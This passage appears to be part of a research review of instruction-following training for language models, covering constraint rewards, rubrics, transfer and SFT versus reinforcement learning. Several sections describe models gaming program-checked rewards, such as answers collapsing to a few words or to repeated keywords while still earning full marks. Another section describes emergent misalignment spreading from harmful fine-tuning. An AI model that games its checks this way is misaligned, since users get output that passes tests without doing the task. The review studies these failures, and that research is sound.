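Developers can also use real prompts to create training data without paying specialists to write new ones. *ULTRAIF* (An, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. A language model split each prompt into a simpler request, its constraints, and questions for checking whether a response met them. For example, it could split "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books" into the request for books and the constraint on tone. An and colleagues then trained another model to add similar constraints to new requests.

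They compared this method with AutoIF, an earlier method that adds constraints a program can check. They also trained a model on ShareGPT alone. All three models started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and were trained with SFT on about 10,000 examples.

| Training data | IFEval, strict | LiveBench, instructions | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT alone | 44.0% | 33.2% | 81.6% | 59.6% |
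| AutoIF | 47.1% | 40.5% | 80.6% | 60.4% |
| UltraIF | 54.0% | 42.2% | 81.9% | 59.5% |

The model trained only on ordinary conversations from ShareGPT provides a control that many of these studies lack. Compared with it, both kinds of constraint training improved scores on IFEval and LiveBench, which have objective checks. On InFoBench and FollowBench, where a language model judges a wider range of constraints, neither kind changed the score by more than about one point at this amount of data. UltraIF did better than AutoIF on three of the four tests, so constraints from real prompts may be the better choice.

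*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of answers to real prompts, ranked using the paper's WildChat checklists. The score on InFoBench rose from 78.1% to 84.1%, and the share of FollowBench tasks with every constraint satisfied rose by about four points. The strict IFEval score barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%. Templated training usually has the opposite result, improving IFEval more than the broader tests.

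Much of the gain on InFoBench may not have come from the checklists. Training on the same prompts with either of two general reward models raised the score to 82.0% or 83.5%, while training on a judging model's ratings made without a checklist lowered it to 76.1%. The checklists' main advantage was that training with them improved scores on all five tests in the study, which none of the alternatives did.

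Ren and colleagues trained models on both constraints that programs can check and constraints that require judgement. In their method, SEIF, one copy of a model adds constraints to existing requests and earns a reward when a second copy fails to satisfy them. The second copy then trains on the harder requests. After three rounds, all five models in the study had improved on IFEval and on AgentIF, whose system prompts come from real agents.

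| Model | IFEval | AgentIF | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +3.9 | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.7 | +6.3 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.6 | +4.0 | −0.1 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | +5.1 | +3.7 | +1.1 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.2 | +5.2 | +0.4 |

The average gain on AgentIF was 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.1 on IFEval. This is encouraging because AgentIF is so different from IFEval. Only one model improved substantially on WritingBench. The training therefore seems to carry over to other sets of explicit instructions more reliably than to writing well. Ren and colleagues didn't train a copy on the program-checked constraints alone, so we can't tell which part of the mixture produced the gains.

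### What happens on prompts from real users?

Arena-Hard comes closest to step 7 of the ladder. Its difficult prompts are based on ones that people sent to chatbots, but a language model, rather than the person who wrote the prompt, judges each answer by comparing it with another model's.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, compared program-checked constraints with rubrics. All their training requests came from ShareGPT. In one version, they added constraints using AutoIF and rewarded the model for passing the checks. In another, a judging model graded answers to the original requests against generated rubrics. Their own method, QUBRIC, first rewrote each request as a specific scenario so that the rubric could state more precisely what a good answer contains.

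| Further training of Qwen2.5-32B | IFEval | MultiChallenge | AdvancedIF | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Program-checked constraints | 89.4 | 45.4 | 81.7 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Rubrics for original requests | 80.4 | 44.5 | 81.2 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics for rewritten requests | 82.3 | 44.5 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

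The AdvancedIF scores are higher here than in the other studies because they count each criterion separately. Training on program-checked constraints raised the IFEval score by 5.4 points but lowered the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts by 7.2, a transfer ratio of −1.3. The ratio for creative writing was −1.7.

On MultiChallenge, by contrast, the program-checked constraints raised the score by 5.2 points, slightly more than either kind of rubric did, for a transfer ratio of 0.96. The training seems to have made the model better at keeping track of instructions in a conversation but worse at producing answers that a judge prefers. It might therefore help a tenant with a long list of requirements but not one who just wants a good email.

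More natural requests didn't always produce a better model either. Training with rubrics for the original requests slightly lowered scores on Arena-Hard, while training with rubrics for the rewritten requests raised them considerably. The rewritten requests were less like what people typed but easier to grade well. This fits the CALIF experiment, in which a better reward helped even with the same templated prompts.

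Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on a shopping assistant, using 200 conversations written for the test. This setting is closer to a commercial product than most benchmarks are. On a 100-point scale of helpfulness, the model trained with verifiable rewards alone scored 55.1, and the one trained with a rubric for each request scored 67.6. They don't give a score from before the training, so the verifiable rewards may also have made the assistant more helpful, though less than the rubrics did.

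Comparing finished models wouldn't show whether constraint training improves answers to people's requests, because developers combine several kinds of training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts constraint training first because it can lower scores on tests such as Arena-Hard, then uses preference training to recover the loss. If the finished model answers people's requests well, the constraint training may have helped, or it may have done harm that the preference training later reversed.

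### The trial that is missing

None of these studies trains a model on templated constraints and then measures what happens when people use it for their own purposes. A developer with a popular chatbot could do this by randomly assigning users to four copies of the same model. The first would get no further training. The second would be trained on requests with templated constraints and rewarded only for passing the checks. The third would be trained on the same requests but also rewarded for the quality of its answers. The fourth would be trained on those requests without the constraints and rewarded only for quality, so that comparing it with the third would show what the constraints added.

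The main outcome should matter to the user. The tenant could report a week later whether she sent the email and how much she had to change first. The developer could also record how often people asked for a correction or gave up, but these signs are ambiguous, since people may stop replying because the answer gave them what they needed or because it was useless.

Detecting a small effect would require many users. Suppose 50% of people use the untrained copy's answer without major changes, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 52%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, each group would need about 9,800 people. That would be a large study for a university, but a company with millions of users could run it on a small fraction of them.

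The developer would also need to repeat the training with different random seeds. Assigning thousands of people to two copies of the model can show which copy they find more useful, but that copy may have turned out better by chance during training.

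## Can constraint training make ordinary answers worse?

Templated constraint training can make ordinary answers worse, at least when the reward depends only on the constraints. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 this way, its score on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. AlpacaEval uses a judging model to compare a model's answers to ordinary requests with answers from a version of GPT-4.

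### How the task drops out of the reward

In the landlord example, one check counts the word "heating" and the other looks for commas. Neither checks whether the email asks for a repair. Each training step then works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. The program scores each answer on the constraints alone, so explaining the problem clearly to the landlord earns nothing.
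3. GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, along with all their other features.
4. Any feature that makes passing easier is more common among these answers, so it becomes more common in the next round, even if it makes the answer less useful.

Constraint training can favour short answers even when no constraint requires them. Suppose that commas are forbidden and each word has a 1% chance of being followed by one. A 100-word email would then pass about 37% of the time and a 20-word email about 82% of the time, so training would favour shorter emails.

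The easiest answer that satisfies the constraints can be long. In the flower-shop example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the answer had to contain at least 972 words, so the model repeated the required keywords in bold. This satisfies the keyword and highlighting constraints, and enough repetition also satisfies the length constraint. The correct answer, a price cut of 19.6 yuan for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan, takes a few lines of algebra, but including it would not have raised the reward.

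### What the model loses

Tülu 3 lost much less on tests with fixed right answers than on AlpacaEval.

| Test | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Ordinary requests, judged by preference | 33.5% | 21.3% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 68.7% | 68.9% |

The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge and reasoning but become worse at writing answers that a judging model prefers. Preference training had raised its AlpacaEval score from 12.4% to 33.5%, and the constraint training undid more than half of that gain. Judging models tend to favour long answers, so some of the fall may reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report how the length changed.

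In the same study, GPT-4.1 also rated answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, with the constraints removed from the prompts it saw. On both tests, it rated the model's answers higher before constraint training than after. This is weaker evidence than the AlpacaEval result, because obeying a constraint can itself make an answer worse. For example, a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will read strangely to a judge who doesn't know about the rule. The trained model obeys more constraints, so it would probably get lower ratings for this reason even if it did the rest of the task just as well.

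### From 114 words to 18

Goldstein and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and collected 200 of its answers to held-out prompts every ten steps. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, but the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was down to 18 words, a decline that a developer who watched only the reward would have missed.

Median length alone doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because a short answer can be good. But 28.5% of answers at step 180 and 38% at step 390 had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8, and some of the examples are plainly useless. One prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model wrote a long series of rising numbers in nested quotation marks, did not solve the problem, and received the full reward. Other late answers consisted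 of empty section headings or one phrase repeated many times.

The same base model trained on LIFT-Train kept a median length between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of its high-scoring answers had fewer than 30 words. LIFT-Train's tasks ask for whole documents, so we would expect longer answers anyway. The flat version of LIFT-Train is a fairer comparison, and the model trained on it also avoided the collapse. This makes the reward the more likely cause of the collapse, although the topics still differ from IFTrain's.

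### Can constraints interfere with solving the task?

Even when a model attempts the task, it may do it less well if it also has to follow constraints. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in 21 existing models with a score they call SustainScore. They first gave each model problems without constraints and kept those it solved. They then turned features of each successful answer into five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. For example, if an answer set up two equations in 90 words, the constraints might require two equations and 90 words. Finally, they gave the model the same problem with these constraints added.

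SustainScore is the percentage of these problems that the model still solves. It should be close to 100%, because the model could meet every requirement by repeating its first answer. The table shows some of the results. The multi-step questions require the model to combine several facts.

| Model | IFEval | Maths | Multi-step questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
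| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 87.2% | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-Z1-32B have nearly the same IFEval score as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but adding constraints to the prompt hurt their coding far more than Claude's. A model can evidently score well on following constraints and still do worse work when it has to follow them.

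The constraints may not have caused the whole loss. A model can solve a problem by luck, and almost any change to the prompt may then make it fail. To test this, Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems to match the length of the versions with constraints, without adding any requirements. The six models in this test solved an average of 94.6% of the longer problems and 89.4% of those with constraints, so about half of the loss appeared without any constraints, though Qi and colleagues call that drop negligible. The test covered only maths, which had the smallest losses. Some failures also came from the grading, which could reject a correct solution because of its format.

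A test with keywords separates the task from the constraint more clearly. Eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their solutions to maths problems. On average they satisfied over 94% of the constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the decline in correct solutions came with the first five keywords. A program that checked only the keywords would give full marks to many wrong solutions.

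The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Models gave more weight to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded, especially near the end of the answer. This fits the idea that constraints draw processing away from the task, but it could also be a result of failure, since a model that is no longer following a solution may have little else to attend to.

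Qi and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any, so their results don't show that templated training makes the interference worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning on maths seemed to cope better with constraints than those trained to imitate long written reasoning. A direct test would measure SustainScore before and after training a model on constraints, with a program's checks as the only reward.

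### Copying the constraint into the answer

Peng's VERIF project derived constraints from existing answers. This guarantees that at least one good answer meets the constraints, but they can reveal too much of it. Suppose a developer turns the tenant's finished email into constraints such as "say that the heating in flat 4 stopped on Monday" and "say that you have reset the boiler twice". A model can satisfy these by copying them into its answer with a few linking words.

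Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, studied this shortcut with news articles. They gave models 25 writing tasks with 39 constraints each, and a judging model counted the constraints each article satisfied. They then had a model summarise each article to a quarter of its length and repeated the check. If a story meets a demand for a happy ending only by adding the sentence "this story has a happy ending", a summary will probably omit that sentence.

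GPT-5 Mini's articles satisfied 89.7% of the constraints, but the summaries satisfied only 48.4%. Llama 3 8B's articles satisfied 50.7% and the summaries 15.2%. Sharma and colleagues take such gaps as a sign of superficial compliance, but a short text has little room for 39 requirements, even if the writer takes them all seriously. In a further test with some harder constraints, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 78.8% in full articles, 29.3% in summaries and 37.1% in articles that were short from the start, so most of its drop from full articles to summaries seems to come from length. Llama 3 8B satisfied 31.2% in full articles, 6.5% in summaries and 21.2% in short articles, so length explains less than half of its drop.

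One remedy is to derive the constraints from two similar articles and keep only what they share. "Begin by describing high schoolers walking out of class across Alaska" then becomes "Begin with a scene that involves students participating in a protest". The shared constraint reveals less of the answer and is closer to what a person might ask before the article exists. Some shared constraints are vague enough that almost any article meets them, so Sharma and colleagues replace those that a model satisfies without seeing them.

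They suspect that rewarding models for satisfying constraints taken from a text would teach the models to copy. This is plausible because copying is an easy way to pass, but they tested only models that had already been trained, so their experiments don't show whether such training has this effect.

### Making the task count

The most direct remedy is to reward the task as well as the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model, which scores how well an answer serves the request. In their formula, V is the reward from the constraint checks, S is the reward model's score, and F is the final reward:

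- F = V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- F = V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- F = V, if V is 0 or lower

They chose 7 because it was about the reward model's average score. An answer's quality affects the reward only if the answer satisfies at least one constraint. The table applies the formula to the three answers to the tenant's request, with invented scores for S. The last two columns show how strongly GRPO would push the model toward or away from each answer.

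| Answer | V | S | F | Push with checks only | Push with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email without commas | 2 | 9 | 3 | +0.71 | +1.34 |
| Same email with one comma | 1 | 9 | 2 | −1.41 | −0.27 |
| "heating heating heating" | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.71 | −1.07 |

Training would now discourage the three-word answer, which would score lower than the email with a comma. But the formula adds only 1.5 points more for a good answer than for a bad one, the same as satisfying one and a half constraints if each counts for one point. With five constraints in the prompt, a useless answer that satisfies all of them scores 4.5, while a good answer that satisfies three scores only 4.

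The reward model restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but at a high cost on unfamiliar constraints.

| Tülu 3 | AlpacaEval | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 33.5% | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Checks only | 21.3% | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Checks and reward model | 31.6% | 86.1% | 30% |

With the reward model, Tülu 3 kept 5 of the 11 points it had gained on IFEval but fewer than 5 of the 19 on IFBench, possibly because many of IFBench's constraints require strange answers, and a model of ordinary preferences will tend to give these low scores. The comparison may exaggerate the loss, because Pyatkin and colleagues report the mixed reward after 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt, while their standard set-up used 16 answers and about 2,000 steps. CALIF's small bonus for natural answers also cut the gain on IFBench by more than half.

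Goldstein and colleagues object that a general score for quality doesn't distinguish doing the task from satisfying the constraints. Their reward instead includes requirements on content. When a task has an outline, following it counts for 10% of the reward, and all other constraints, whether a program or a language model checks them, count for 90%.

The paper says that an answer which meets only the formatting constraints would score close to zero, but its formula doesn't seem to guarantee this. If a program can check half of the constraints that make up 90% of the reward, an answer with no useful content could still earn nearly half of the full reward. The models didn't learn to exploit this in the reported runs, perhaps because writing about the topic earned much more.

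Judging content also introduces errors. On 305 answers that people had labelled, the judging model accepted 221 of the 227 that people accepted, but also 45 of the 78 that people rejected. When it read the whole document instead of only the relevant section, it accepted 68 of those 78. A lenient judge still somewhat rewards the model being trained for writing about the topic, but it could eventually teach that model to write text that only looks adequate. A developer also has to pay for a large model to read every answer, whereas counting commas costs almost nothing.

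### People also get stuck in a practised method

Negative transfer in people can look similar. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. Here are three problems of the kind he used, with numbers from *Mind the Trap*, a later study:

| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
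| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | B − A − 2C |
| Either method works | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | B − A − 2C or A − C |
| Only the short method works | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | A − C |

Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports on one group of first-year college students. After six practice problems, they used the long method in 77% of their solutions to the next two problems, although the short method would have worked.

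Luchins thought that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to different amounts of practice. Everyone then had two problems that either method could solve, one that only the short method could solve, and two more that worked with either.

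| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the short-method problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both later problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The groups were small, but the overall decline is clear. The students solved nearly all the practice problems and got faster with more practice, so the harm didn't show in their practice results. Similarly, the harm in the IFTrain run didn't show in the reward, which rose.

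The comparison is imperfect because the students kept using a method that was longer than necessary, while the model gradually did less work. Most students also still got the right answer whenever the long method could produce it, whereas the model often stopped doing the task.

A single problem on which the long method failed led many students to switch to the short one. In the group with ten practice problems, none used the short method on both problems before it, but 60% used it on both problems after it. Mixing ordinary requests for which keywords alone earn no reward into a model's training might have a similar effect. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest combining constraint training with rewards for other tasks, such as maths and chat, but leave that experiment to future work.

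## Why does some fine-tuning spread widely while some stays narrow?

Templated constraint training seems to do little for requests written by people, but other kinds of fine-tuning have improved models on types of task they weren't trained on. In 2021 researchers at Google built FLAN by rewriting more than sixty existing datasets as instructions and training a language model on them. They sorted the datasets into types, such as translation and reading comprehension, and tested the model on types they had left out of its training. FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model without this training, on 20 of 25 datasets. BigScience, a research collaboration, got similar results with its model T0 the same year.

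*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) explains that OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on varied instructions without clear boundaries between tasks, and tested it on the kind of instructions that users give. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages.

A model could handle new tasks and still depend on a familiar style of instruction. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) reports that models trained on bare task names couldn't handle instructions in full sentences, and that models trained on paragraph-long instructions performed worse when given single sentences.

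### Training on answers alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that models can learn to follow instructions from surprisingly limited training. They trained one copy of a model on LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with good answers. They trained a second copy on only the answers, with each request left blank, and other copies on a single narrow task each, such as writing poems from their titles.

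A judging model then compared each copy's answers to ordinary requests with the answers of the copy trained on both requests and answers. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
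| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone worked nearly as well as training on requests and answers together. One explanation is that the base model can already match answers to requests. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than a good answer to some other request in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than after instruction tuning (77.4%). But the base model presumably gave both answers such low probabilities that it wrote something else.

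The narrow tasks are harder to explain, because a poem is not a useful answer to a question about tax. The models mostly wrote poems or code only when the request resembled their training data, and otherwise gave ordinary answers. Hewitt and colleagues even got reasonable answers from Llama 2 without training it, by adding three handwritten rules that gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. This version scored 24.4%.

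Llama 2 may have seen instructions during pretraining, which would make these results less surprising, but OLMo's results were similar and its developers had not intentionally included any. A more important limit for templated constraints is that these scores measure whether a model gives a good answer at all. Hewitt and colleagues take scores above about 10% as a sign of reasonable responses. A model could reach that level and still write five bullet points when the user asked for three.

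### Is most of the ability already there?

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the paper LIMA proposed in 2023. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is also true of following constraints, a developer might need only a few simple templates to bring out an ability the model already has.

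*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Some critics took it to mean that performance should stop improving after a little fine-tuning. They found many tasks on which performance kept improving with much more fine-tuning, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete.

The paper replaces the vague terms with a measure of how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given level of performance. This information takes the form of a program, and the shorter the program, the easier the ability is to bring out. A one-line prompt would count as a very short program, and a large set of changes to the model's parameters as a long one. Post-trained models needed much shorter programs than pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance. So pretraining can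 put an ability within reach, and later training still makes it much easier to bring out.

Changing a model's style can also make its answers more accurate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the stylistic part of what alignment training adds and gave it to a base model. The base model had often answered directly, and sometimes wrongly. With the added style, it worked through problems step by step and gave more reasonable answers. Opening with a phrase such as "To find" could change the rest of the answer.

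Other changes affect more than style. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training altered how models used information from a text to answer a question about it. The changes involved weights in the early layers, not only the final ones, and affected the quality of the models' judgements. The models' representation of the text changed much less, so the hypothesis seems to hold better for how a model represents information than for how it uses it.

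### Fictional families and coloured shapes

Synthetic training can help with real tasks that look very different from it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small models on puzzles generated by rules. In one kind of puzzle, the model reads articles about invented people and might have to name the nephew of the birdwatcher's friend. The other puzzles involve arithmetic, family trees, and people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

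The researchers then tested the models on five sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. These questions are mostly about the real world, so the invented facts were of no use. Scores still rose on all five sets. After training on the puzzles about invented people, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 56% to 131% higher than before. Its written reasoning also contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the reward had depended only on the final answer. Training on real questions worked better, but they cost more to collect.

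Kabra and colleagues checked whether the models had just learned to put their answers in the right place. Rewarding only the answer's format raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on HotpotQA, one of the five sets, from 36 to 38 out of 100, but it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 2 to 43. Much of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's gain from the puzzles therefore probably came from formatting.

Training on simple images has produced similar transfer. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw coloured circles, squares and triangles. A prompt might ask for three red circles to the left of two blue squares, and a program checked the pixels for the right number, colour, shape and position. The model's success rate on a test of such scenes rose from 2.8% to 28.3%.

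On GenEval, which uses prompts about everyday objects, the model's score rose from 61.6 to 72.9 out of 100, a transfer ratio of 0.44. The largest gains were in position and counting, which the training had covered. People preferred the trained model's images in 71.6% of comparisons on 160 natural prompts (95% confidence interval, 65.9% to 77.1%). But those prompts came from benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how satisfied people would be with images they needed.

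The training also slightly lowered two of the ten automatic scores outside the synthetic test, including one for aesthetic quality. In one example, the model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, much like the shapes it had trained on. Combining the synthetic tasks with another reward restored the shading.

Like IFTrain, both projects used templates and checked the results with programs, so neither feature can be enough to prevent transfer. The results probably differ because of how much of the task the reward covers. A model can't pass one of Kabra's puzzles without finding the answer. In the image tasks, the constraints make up the whole request, and another check fails any image containing unrequested objects. But in IFTrain, "heating heating heating" can earn full marks even though it contains no request to the landlord.

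Fine-tuning probably also spreads more widely when it teaches a skill that other tasks need. Drawing three cups requires counting, which a model can practice on circles, and combining facts about real people takes the same skill as combining facts about invented ones. But writing a good email seldom requires leaving out commas.

### Bad behaviour can spread further than good advice

Fine-tuning can also spread behaviour that nobody intended to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained only to write insecure code could endorse extremist politics, misogyny and rule by AI. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical or financial advice.

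In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied where harmful behaviour spreads after fine-tuning. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation) to make twelve types of prompt. They trained a model on harmful answers to one type at a time and tested it on all twelve.

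The harmful behaviour spread readily between topics but less between tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice would therefore be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad summary of a medical article. Advice and tutoring did affect each other strongly, though, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do.

Some tasks leave less room for harmful answers. A summary of a maths passage can hardly be harmful and still make sense, while an answer about a risky investment can. But this doesn't explain the whole pattern, because models trained on harmful tutoring did worse than models trained on harmful critiques on the same tutoring prompts.

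Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an artificial language and a small model they pretrained themselves, so that they could control how similar the tasks were. Changing the task again reduced the spread more than changing the domain. In this setting, unwanted behaviour also spread further across domains when the model had learned the task well. They suggest that a model may use the same internal process for a well-learned task whatever the topic, so changing that process affects every topic. However, this comparison had only six tasks.

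This pattern may help explain why templated training can have narrow benefits and broad costs. Practice at counting keywords should mainly help with other counting tasks. But a model trained on IFTrain also practises answering requests in general, and the reward does little to encourage good answers. The model could learn a habit of answering poorly that carries over to any topic. Tülu 3's score on ordinary requests fell by 12 points after constraint training, even though the test isn't about templated constraints. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and giving a poor answer is a much milder problem than giving a harmful one.

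Good behaviour also spread widely in Askin's experiments. Training a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations reduced harmful answers to nearly zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. These models had already had extensive safety training, which may have made good behaviour easy to restore. Preference training on ordinary requests might similarly repair much of the damage from constraint training, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses it for that purpose.

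### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Some researchers think the training method, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), determines how far learning spreads. In 2025 Chu and colleagues summed up their results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". They trained models on tasks such as a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that performance on the changed tasks kept falling as SFT continued. RL improved performance on those tasks.

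Kabra and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained models on their arithmetic puzzles. They trained some models with SFT on complete worked solutions and others with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the right answer. The HotpotQA score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Model | Training | Arithmetic puzzles | HotpotQA | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
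| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 35.7 | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SFT | 77.4% | 40.0 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 47.9 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 59.4 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SFT | 77.4% | 57.6 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 66.6 | 0.10 |

The smaller model learned the puzzles better with SFT but improved more on HotpotQA with reinforcement learning. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT failed to teach the models to combine facts. The result for the larger model is less convincing, because rewarding it only for the format of its answers raised its HotpotQA score to about 64. Most of its seven-point gain from reinforcement learning could therefore have come from formatting.

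Several researchers have replied that such comparisons give SFT poor training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data is suitable. In one study described in the survey, SFT on written-out reasoning with varied prompts generalised better than reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that another influential comparison used relatively short training runs. It argues that the result depends on the optimisation, the data and the ability of the starting model.

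The amount of data may be just as important. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 16 answers to each prompt, while an SFT dataset often has only one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods more fairly on Qwen models. SFT generalised much better when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning did. It generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same total budget for generating answers, including incorrect ones. With a careful mixture of data sources as well, SFT did better.

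These replies also suggest a reason for Kabra's result. The program that generated the arithmetic puzzles also produced their worked solutions, so the solutions were probably very uniform. A model that imitates them may learn their format along with the arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, which are likely to be more varied and closer to the way it already reasons.

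Variety also seems to matter for following instructions. *Only-IF* (2024) describes controlled experiments in which models adapted better to unfamiliar instructions when the training instructions came from more varied domains. A thousand requests about different topics may be less varied than they seem if they all use the same kinds of constraint.

Reinforcement learning may have an advantage when a program can check the whole answer and good written examples are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee wide transfer. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most of GRPO's lead over DPO was on familiar constraints, and the IFTrain model that shortened its answers to 18 words had also been trained with GRPO. Many comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning also measure how much a model forgets, which is different from how well it handles something new.

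### Is there one signal for obeying instructions?

If constraint training improves a general ability, the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) might contain a common signal whenever it is about to obey an instruction. Researchers look for such signals with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the model's behaviour from its activations.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction. They found a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases, that distinguished successes from failures. They then tested the probes on familiar types of instruction attached to new tasks, and on new types of instruction.

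A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the probe ranks every success above every failure. With activations from the first token, the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on new types of instruction. Using 25 types of instruction didn't solve the problem. A probe that can predict whether a model will avoid commas in a poem may therefore also work for an email, but it probably won't work for a limit on length.

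Moving the activations along this direction made models follow instructions more often than random changes did. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction had more to do with the phrasing of a prompt than with the difficulty of the task. This could help explain why a small change in wording sometimes made a model fail in the IFEval++ tests.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, using probes for nine tasks in three models. They argue that models coordinate several skills instead of using one universal mechanism. Probes could miss a common mechanism if the model represents it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect, but two studies with different tasks both failed to find one.

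### Steering a model towards a constraint

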